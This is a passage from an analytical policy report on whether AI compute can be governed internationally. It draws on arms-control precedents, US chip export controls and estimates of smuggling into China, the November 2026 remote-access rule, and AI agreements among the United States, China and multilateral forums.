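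The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 fits the argument about numbers much better. It can't take effect until 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors, have ratified it. By 2025 nine of them, including the United States, Russia, China and India, had not ratified it or had withdrawn their ratification. If each of the 44 independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would do so would be about 10%. The rule gave every technically capable state a veto, which new holders of compute would also have if the argument is right. But the negotiators chose that rule, and a different one would have let the treaty take effect without the holdouts. In practice most states have behaved as if it were in force, and only North Korea announced nuclear tests between 1999 and 2025.

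### Transparency against security

An inspector who can tell whether a state is cheating may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Their model has two states. B can arm in secret, and A can respond by attacking or by arming too. A deal would save both sides these costs, but B will keep to it only if

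*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

In each period, a secret effort to arm costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. *S* is the total value the deal saves, *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if the deal collapsed, and *δ* is the weight B puts on the next period. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, which assumes that A gives B everything the deal saves in return for its restraint. The right side is what B can expect to gain.

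Suppose *δ* is 0.95, *S* is 2, *G* is 10 and *k* is 0.2. If an effort to arm has a 10% chance of success, A needs at least a 33% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, A needs an 87% chance. A state that can arm quickly therefore has to accept much closer monitoring.

B will also refuse monitoring that reveals too much, because A may then do better by using the information to attack than by keeping the deal. If B could safely accept no more than a 60% chance of detection in this example, the two states could make a deal in the first case but not in the second.

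Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of historical cases, including Iraq. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes. That office also handled his personal security, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams while it was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but the US government took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

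Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes and only inspectors could have checked whether they had. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. The number of states involved does not explain the difference well, because much the same group negotiated over both weapons.

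Better procedures can sometimes ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States wanted to inspect Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, until American officials realised that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 banned intermediate-range missiles but let each side permanently monitor only one of the other's factories. A sensor there could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

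The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and Russia collapsed in 2019. In 2022, Russia stopped inspections under the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. It later cited Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Having only two parties did not protect either treaty from disputes between those parties.

The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. But three sets of cases are a small and selective sample, and the number of states is not one of the variables. More members could worsen the conflict between inspection and secrecy. If every member can see the inspection results, each state has to worry about the member most hostile to it. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would spy on their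 nuclear industry. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside inspectorate could help by revealing only whether a state complies, but every member would have to trust it to keep the rest secret.

### Telling military from civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapons technologies to find out which make this conflict severe. They split some into more than one case because the technology changed so much over time, for a total of 29 cases. They rated each case on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armies and the economy use the technology. Widespread use matters because it makes an inspector more likely to see secrets unrelated to the treaty.

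| | Easy to tell military from civilian uses | Hard to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | 2 cases, both with agreements (long-range missiles from 1970, early space technology) | 6 cases, with agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology but not on early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| **Many uses** | 16 cases, many with some limits, 8 of which had no inspections or other cooperative monitoring | 5 cases, with one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention |

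Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on limiting anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and inspections would have exposed some of the most sensitive American technology. Yet in June 1979 the two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles. By then, they could easily distinguish those missiles from civilian rockets.

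Nuclear technology was easier to inspect than its importance might suggest. Inspectors have to enter enrichment plants because civilian and military ones are hard to tell apart from outside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries.

Both studies identify an obstacle that has blocked agreement between as few as two states, but neither measures how much harder agreement becomes with twenty. The ratings also require judgement, and Vaynman's two studies explain the missile agreements of the 1970s differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets themselves, after the superpowers moved military missiles into underground silos and kept launching civilian rockets from open pads. Both changes may have helped, and with so few cases it is hard to separate their effects.

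### Could more nuclear states make the world safer?

The treaties above are based on the view that the spread of a dangerous capability is bad. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, disputed this in a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*. Waltz argued that wars often start because leaders expect to win with tolerable losses, and that nuclear weapons make this expectation absurd. He thought even a small arsenal deters an attacker who can't be sure of destroying all of it. Weak states could therefore protect themselves, and new nuclear states would become more cautious, as the old ones had. Waltz favoured a slow spread that would give everyone time to adjust.

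Scott Sagan replied that organisations control nuclear weapons, and that these organisations make mistakes and pursue their own interests. Military officers may favour attacking a rival before it is fully armed, or may neglect to protect their own weapons from a first strike. Sagan also uncovered accidents that are hard to reconcile with Waltz's theory. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. A faulty alarm then sent pilots in Wisconsin running to their nuclear-armed planes, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

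Both sides can cite India and Pakistan. The two countries fought a war in 1999, a year after each had tested nuclear weapons, which counts against the claim that nuclear states avoid war with each other. But they kept it limited, as Waltz would have expected. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there have never been more than nine nuclear states at a time, so this record can't show that twenty-five would be as safe.

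Waltz's case depends on features of nuclear weapons that AI may lack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim usually knows whom to punish, whereas the source of a cyberattack may remain unclear. Deterrence also does not prevent harm that a system's owner did not intend. If Sagan is right about accidents, each additional state that runs dangerous AI adds another organisation that could make a mistake, with or without a treaty.

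### How AI chips compare with fissile material

People who propose an international agency for AI often have the IAEA in mind, and chips do resemble fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. Both are hard to make, a state needs a lot of either for the most dangerous uses, and inspectors can measure how much a site holds.

Nuclear inspections were tolerable because fissile material has few uses, whereas one data centre may serve commercial customers, scientists, spies and the army. Daley points out that an inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute and how its best laboratory works. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study because they are not weapons, but say that most of the technologies they excluded would be very widely used and that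 their military and civilian uses would be hard to distinguish. That would put chips in the same group as anti-satellite weapons. Large training clusters may be a somewhat easier case than chips in general, because they are fewer and more specialised.

The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb also changes only slowly as engineering improves. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough. A limit on compute, by contrast, would have to become stricter every year to keep the same effect.

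Violations would also be harder to detect in time. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material within a month, which would be far too slow for a one-gigawatt data centre that could finish a forbidden training run in days. Confiscating the chips afterwards would not remove copies of the model. By contrast, a state that diverts uranium still has to turn it into a weapon, and the amount of material limits how many bombs it can make.

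Uranium is also easier to trace than chips. Inspectors can find tiny particles of it years after someone has tried to clean up a site, as they did in Syria. A chip carries no physical trace of the models it has trained, so inspectors would depend on records from the operator or the hardware. A customer can also use chips remotely from another country, which nobody can do with uranium.

In one respect, chips are easier to control than highly enriched uranium, because a stock of chips becomes outdated within a few years while the uranium remains usable for generations. A state that loses access to new chips therefore falls behind its rivals, though its old chips can still run any model that fits on them.

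Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the IAEA's tools to see which could work for AI. A shared database of public information about models and hardware looks feasible now, because researchers could build it without any government's consent. A complete inventory of the chips in each data centre, the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's lists of nuclear material, rates low on feasibility. The difficulty Krawec identifies is political, since no international body has the power to demand such an inventory.

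## What chip export controls show about enforcement across many countries

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, yet by the end of 2025 smuggled chips probably made up about a third of China's AI compute. These controls are the closest thing so far to a real-world test of enforcing rules on AI hardware across borders. Nvidia may design a chip in California, have TSMC make it in Taiwan and sell it in a server to a company in Singapore, which installs it in Malaysia. The United States claims authority over the chip at every step because the factories use American technology. It can therefore set the rule without anyone else's consent, but it relies on companies and officials in several countries to make it work.

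### From a line around China to the whole world

CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) describes the US export controls of 7 October 2022 as a landmark in US-China relations. They stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed just within the limits. A year later, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to those chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also began to require licences for exports to more than forty other countries from which buyers might pass chips on to China.

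That same month, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, predicted that smuggling would grow because the number of controlled chips in the world would rise quickly and the best chips on sale elsewhere would pull further ahead of those China could buy legally. Neither reason concerns the number of countries that hold chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the licence requirement to the whole world and placed countries in three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, countries under a US arms embargo could buy nothing, and most of the rest faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027, unless approved operators or a deal with Washington raised it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* attributes the change mainly to the growing flow of chips to China through third countries. The cap would also have kept most countries below the 100,000 H100s needed for a month-long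 training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule days before companies had to start complying on 15 May 2025. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, both industry and US allies had protested. This is some evidence for the argument that coordination is harder with more countries, since a rule that reached every country gave every country a reason to object. But a new president who disliked the old one's policy could have dropped it anyway.

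While Malaysia and Singapore were under pressure to help enforce US limits on chip sales to China, Washington changed those limits about once every six months. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to allow sales again. China then restricted H20 imports itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales of the much more powerful H200 by replacing a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review.

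### The rule of November 2026

The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and adds two licence requirements.

One export control covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusually high risk that someone will divert them. Officials can add other countries to the list. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if suppliers report on the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

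The other requirement applies to data centres anywhere in the world, including American-owned ones. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later must get a licence at that point, and one that already had them has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

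"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. To get a chip's TPP, multiply its speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold works out at

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take more than five weeks to perform 10²⁴ operations and over ten years to perform 10²⁶, so the threshold is far below what frontier training needs. A Chinese company could in theory rent just under 760 H100s at each of 132 sites to reach 100,000, but Morrison Foerster notes that the rule adds together data centres whose operators link them to work as one. The rule probably restricts training more tightly than inference, because training a single model across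 the sites would need such links, while running separate copies of a finished model would not.

TPP also ignores memory. IFP, another Washington think tank, describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more and better memory, which makes it superior for inference. A data centre with 750 H200s could therefore stay under the threshold and serve more users than one with 750 H100s.

Governments as well as companies could face penalties under the rule. The bureau says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them or make it harder for them to buy chips. Like the trade penalty in the repeated game, these measures would apply only to the offending country.

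### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's compute at the low end of that range and more than half at the high end.

Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first was based on diversion, meaning chips that left the legal supply chain. Allegations in court documents and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 cover almost 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of diversion comes to light, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax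 evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate was 530,000.

For its second estimate, Epoch AI started from resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplied the number of vendors in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling, and got a median of 700,000.

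Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. If investigators and journalists find 80% of diverted chips, 300,000 alleged chips imply a total of 375,000, but if they find only 10%, the total is 3 million, before any discount for false allegations. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't determine from the evidence which rate is closer to the truth. It averaged two estimates to get a final range narrower than either, but averaging reduces uncertainty only to the extent that the estimates' errors are independent. Some of the same chips appear in both estimates, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

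Other researchers have made similar estimates. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, though the number could be as low as 10,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's comparison in H100-equivalents, with the likely range in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
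| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher figure, estimating that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1.35 million H100-equivalents at the ratio used earlier for OpenAI's data centres. The SemiAnalysis estimate includes most of 2026, however, and rests partly on private data.

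By Epoch AI's estimates, chip smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025. World AI compute grew about as fast, so smugglers do not seem to have taken a larger share of it. This fits the first of the two reasons CNAS gave in 2023. The estimates give no sign that enforcement was getting worse as more countries built data centres, but their ranges are too wide to show a moderate change in either direction.

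Whether 660,000 chips is a lot depends on the purpose of the rule. Epoch AI estimates that they amount to roughly 3% of the world's AI compute, and the United States kept a huge lead over China despite them. But that month-long run at 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 100,000 chips, less than a sixth as many, so a system that let through the same 3% could preserve a lead and still fail to enforce a cap on training. The chips did not all go to one buyer, though. Vendors in China described orders of 200 or 300 at a time, and someone would have had to gather a great many of these in one place for such a run.

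### The Malaysian trade gap

In a separate check using customs records, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion consisted entirely of AI servers like those in the largest smuggling prosecution, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. These may include chips that prosecutors and journalists had already found, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice.

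Gaps like this also have innocent causes. Nanos and colleagues explain that China records the country where goods were made, while an exporter such as Taiwan records where it sends them. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear as Malaysian in China's records and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. Countries' trade figures commonly exclude goods that only pass through a port. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

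The prices make the innocent explanations less convincing. Nanos and colleagues calculate that the Indonesian and Malaysian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for ordinary servers. This suggests many of the shipments contained AI chips, but it doesn't show who broke the law or whether officials in Malaysia knew.

Trade in the other direction is even harder to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* (2025). Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres quickly, and buyers everywhere had reason to stock up before the Diffusion Rule's deadline in May.

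### Too many countries, or something else?

Adding countries can make smuggling harder or easier. If a smuggled chip has to pass through three countries and each catches 30% of such chips, only 34% get through, because each country adds another check. But if smugglers can choose among ten routes and one has no checks, they can use it to avoid the checks on the other nine. The second effect supports the argument that enforcement gets harder as compute spreads, and the bureau evidently expects this effect, since the new rule lets officials add countries to the list of five.

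The known cases, however, are concentrated in a few places and even fewer companies. Two companies account for about 90% of the diversion in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The other company is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. The allegations are mostly unproven, and Epoch AI estimates that anywhere from zero to 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips reached China. Small smugglers are also harder to find, so the known cases exaggerate the concentration. Still, closer checks on these two companies might have prevented more diversion than agreements with many governments.

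Nanos and colleagues go further and think the largest single source is re-export from the United States itself. They share the supporting data only with subscribers, so this is hard to assess. If they are right, adding or removing transit states would make only a limited difference.

Weak incentives to enforce the controls are easier to document. Malaysia attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment between 2021 and November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, it drew 123.5 billion ringgit for data centres and cloud computing, and Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that some of the projects depend on demand from Chinese companies. Malaysia would have lost some of this investment if it had enforced the controls strictly, while the benefit, a slower Chinese AI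 industry, would have gone mainly to the United States.

Malaysia's behaviour is consistent with those incentives. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that twenty months later the government was still considering a law to let it monitor data centres and their chips. It moved faster once its own economy was at risk. By mid-November 2026 banks had halted about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres, and Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) describes cooperation among the three governments. The trade ministry then told operators to comply with the new rule and began to investigate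 alleged re-exports.

Singapore shows that a transit state can act earlier. In April 2025 it warned companies not to use the city to evade other countries' export controls, WorldECR (2025) reported, and it charged three men with fraud. The servers in that case were worth $390 million, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Singapore could prosecute because lying to a supplier is a crime there, but even a willing government is limited because breaking an American licensing rule is not in itself an offence under Singaporean law.

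### The legal way round

Chinese companies could use chips without smuggling them. The bureau concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia that could not legally send a server to Shanghai could therefore rent it to a customer in Shanghai. The new rule's text implies that some of those past arrangements were illegal, a claim that Morrison Foerster call contestable.

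Companies used this route early. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company under US sanctions, rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. This plan did not require bringing anything covered by the controls into China.

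Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China has rented, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes it. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's available compute. Combined with Epoch AI's figures, that would imply roughly 300,000 to 500,000 rented H100-equivalents. Both numbers are uncertain, so the inference is rough, but it suggests that the amount rented was a large fraction of the amount smuggled. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't see what China does with rented compute unless cloud companies have to check who their customers are.

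A single government created this gap with a legal opinion about cloud computing and left it open for years after it became important, so the number of countries had little to do with it. Part of the gap remains because the new rule governs chips that leave the United States or move between or within other countries. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill has not become law.

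Enforcement of existing rules was also weak. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the bureau's hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company and the public charges. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found diverted chips by searching six months of public documents and trade data. If outsiders could find them that way, governments that can demand company records could presumably have found more.

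### The first weeks of the new rule

Events in November 2026 suggest that a determined government can still affect many countries at once, without a treaty, while supply is concentrated. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that, even before the rule, Nvidia had told its cloud partners abroad that at least 51% of their business must be with non-Chinese customers. Within ten days of the announcement, sellers were offering thousands of B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, that they had meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Stan (2026) adds in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that Asian data centres were looking for American tenants and that Nvidia had reportedly stopped sending servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

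Chinese buyers could still get the chips, but at a large markup. Vendors in Shenzhen were openly selling B300 servers for as much as $3.4 million, or five to six times the American price (Ferreira 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). In the earlier cases that Epoch AI collected, smuggled chips cost about one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. These are asking prices for different products, but if they are at all representative, a given budget now buys less than half as much smuggled compute as before. That would hinder a company trying to build a cluster of 100,000 chips far more than one that needs only eight.

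It is too early to tell whether the effect will last. The thousands of second-hand B300s on the market create new opportunities for diversion. Chips that report their location when technicians query them would help, if they work, but smugglers may already be looking for a country that isn't on the list.

### Unwilling buyers and willing parties

Chip export controls probably make enforcement look harder than it would be among states that all wanted a rule to succeed, because China never agreed to the controls. The Chinese government doesn't forbid the resale of smuggled chips, Chinese companies badly want them, and everyone who handles a successful shipment makes money. If China had signed an agreement, its police and customs officers would help enforce it. Chinese officials could visit shops in Shenzhen to see what was on sale, so American investigators would not have to work it out from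 Malaysian trade figures.

Chip export controls also discriminate by design, which gives transit states a grievance that an equal rule might avoid. On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the new rule for American companies but refused to extend limits to investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). A cap on dangerous training that applied equally to Americans and Chinese would not make Malaysia choose between its two largest sources of business. Malaysia would still have to turn away some customers, and might need something in return, such as the guaranteed chip supply that a treaty among suppliers could provide.

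In other ways, the comparison makes an agreement look easier than it would be. The United States wrote its rule alone and could change it in a day, with authority over nearly all the world's advanced chips. A group of states would first have to agree on a threshold as specific as 12,000,000 TPP, and then on every exemption. A government could also join an agreement and later decide to cheat. It could use the same brokers, front companies and rented servers that Chinese buyers use now, with the added advantage that its own officials would report to the inspectors.

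## What AI diplomacy has achieved with few and with many states

Since 2023, governments have made AI agreements in groups of almost every size, from two states to the whole UN membership. By December 2026, bilateral talks between the United States and China had produced a few narrow, practical promises, but no limit on what either country develops and no way to check what the other is doing. This suggests that the number of parties is not the main obstacle, because if it were, the two countries should have achieved more on their own than at summits with dozens of others.

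The table lists the main agreements by date. The two entries for November 2026 rest on press reports.

| Agreement | Governments | US | China | Main promise | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action on military AI (February 2023) | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Use military AI responsibly | None |
| US-led declaration on military AI (2023) | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | Follow good practice, such as testing and legal review | None |
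| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Study severe risks together | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement (May 2024) | 27 and the EU | Yes | No | Work towards shared limits for severe risk | None |
| Council of Europe convention (September 2024) | 57 and the EU negotiated it | Signed | No | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Members report to each other |
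| Seoul blueprint on military AI (September 2024) | About 60 | Yes | No | Keep humans responsible, including for nuclear weapons | None |
| US-China nuclear statement (November 2024) | 2 | Yes | Yes | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | About 60, with some organisations | No | Yes | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | None |
| UN resolution on a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue (August 2025) | All UN members, by consensus | Yes | Yes | Publish a yearly scientific report and hold regular discussions | None |
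| A Coruña declaration on military AI (February 2026) | 35 | No | No | Keep humans responsible, assess risks, test systems | None |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | Nearly 90, with some organisations | Yes | Yes | Support voluntary initiatives | None |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | 2 | Yes | Yes | Discuss risks and communicate about incidents | None |
| Supply-chain pact (November 2026) | 9 | Yes | No | Protect AI technology and supplies from China-related risks | Unclear |
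| US-China understanding on military AI (November 2026) | 2 | Yes | Yes, by the US account | Keep humans involved in major military action | None announced |

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty on the list. None of the agreements appears to let inspectors examine a company's models or a country's data centres.

### Larger summits with vaguer promises

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China and 26 other countries acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and agreed to study the risks together. Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries went a little further and promised to define by the next summit the point at which a model's risks become severe. China took part in the Seoul talks but did not sign.

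Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, made a stronger promise in Seoul. Each would set its own limits for severe risks, and would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those limits. But each company also judges whether it has kept to its limits, so it can decide how strict the promise is.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared limits. About 60 governments and organisations, including China, signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, nearly 90, including both the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives.

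The summits support the argument that agreement gets harder with more states better than anything else in AI diplomacy, because their promises about severe risks became vaguer as more countries took part. But the hosts and the politics also changed. France and India wanted to talk about investment and access to AI, and the US government elected in 2024 opposed international AI rules. So even a summit of only 28 countries in New Delhi might have produced much the same text.

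The number of signatures is also a poor guide to how many states have compute. The Oxford census found large cloud providers' AI chips in 33 countries, so most of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration had none. India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are now building big data centres, signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement at the early summits. But signing required very little of them, and India did not endorse the military texts of 2023 and 2024.

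### A treaty and a UN panel

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated its convention with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. States that join the convention must offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated, report on what they have done, and make sure AI systems respect human rights. On paper, these 57 states accepted more obligations than the United States and China ever have between themselves.

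They managed this partly by leaving out the hardest subjects. The convention excludes national defence, lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use. It therefore does little about dangerous training runs. Many of its European signatories had to follow stricter EU law anyway, so the convention changes what they do less than its legal form suggests.

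The EU's AI Act is the most demanding set of AI rules that a group of states has adopted. All 27 members must apply it, and developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce serious risks or face fines. The EU could do this because it already had courts, a common market and majority voting. Even so, the London think tank Chatham House reports that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the rules for the largest models, and that the EU set aside only €1 billion to implement and enforce the act.

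The UN has involved all its member states in AI diplomacy but has asked less of them. In August 2025 they agreed by consensus to set up a panel of 40 scientists, who report each year on non-military AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can impose rules. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

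Chatham House warns that deciding by consensus, as the UN usually does, tends to reduce texts to what the least willing member will accept. This supports the argument that coordination is harder with more states. The vote on the panel shows that a majority can instead appoint scientists over American objections. But a majority can't make an American company delay a model, and the US government's consent matters more for that than the consent of the other 192 governments.

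### Military AI

At a 2023 conference on military AI in The Hague, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action. About as many endorsed a more detailed blueprint at the 2024 conference in Seoul, but China did not. At the February 2026 conference in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration with more concrete commitments, and neither the United States nor China signed.

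The drop from 60 to 35 may partly reflect the usual trade-off between an agreement's depth and its membership, because some governments were uneasy about the more concrete text. But adding states can't explain why China left after the first conference, since the group had not grown.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States sent officials who specialised in national security and technology.

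Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of US-China talks on AI modest. The main result came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was apparently the first time China had said so publicly. The United States had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, so the statement required no change in US policy.

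The Geneva channel then lapsed with the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that, as of September 2026, the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

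President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived US-China talks on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but doesn't mention AI. A few days after the visit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two accounts differ in emphasis more than they contradict each other, because US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said much the same as the spokesperson, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

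Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to the United States within days, and both governments then published what they had agreed on AI.

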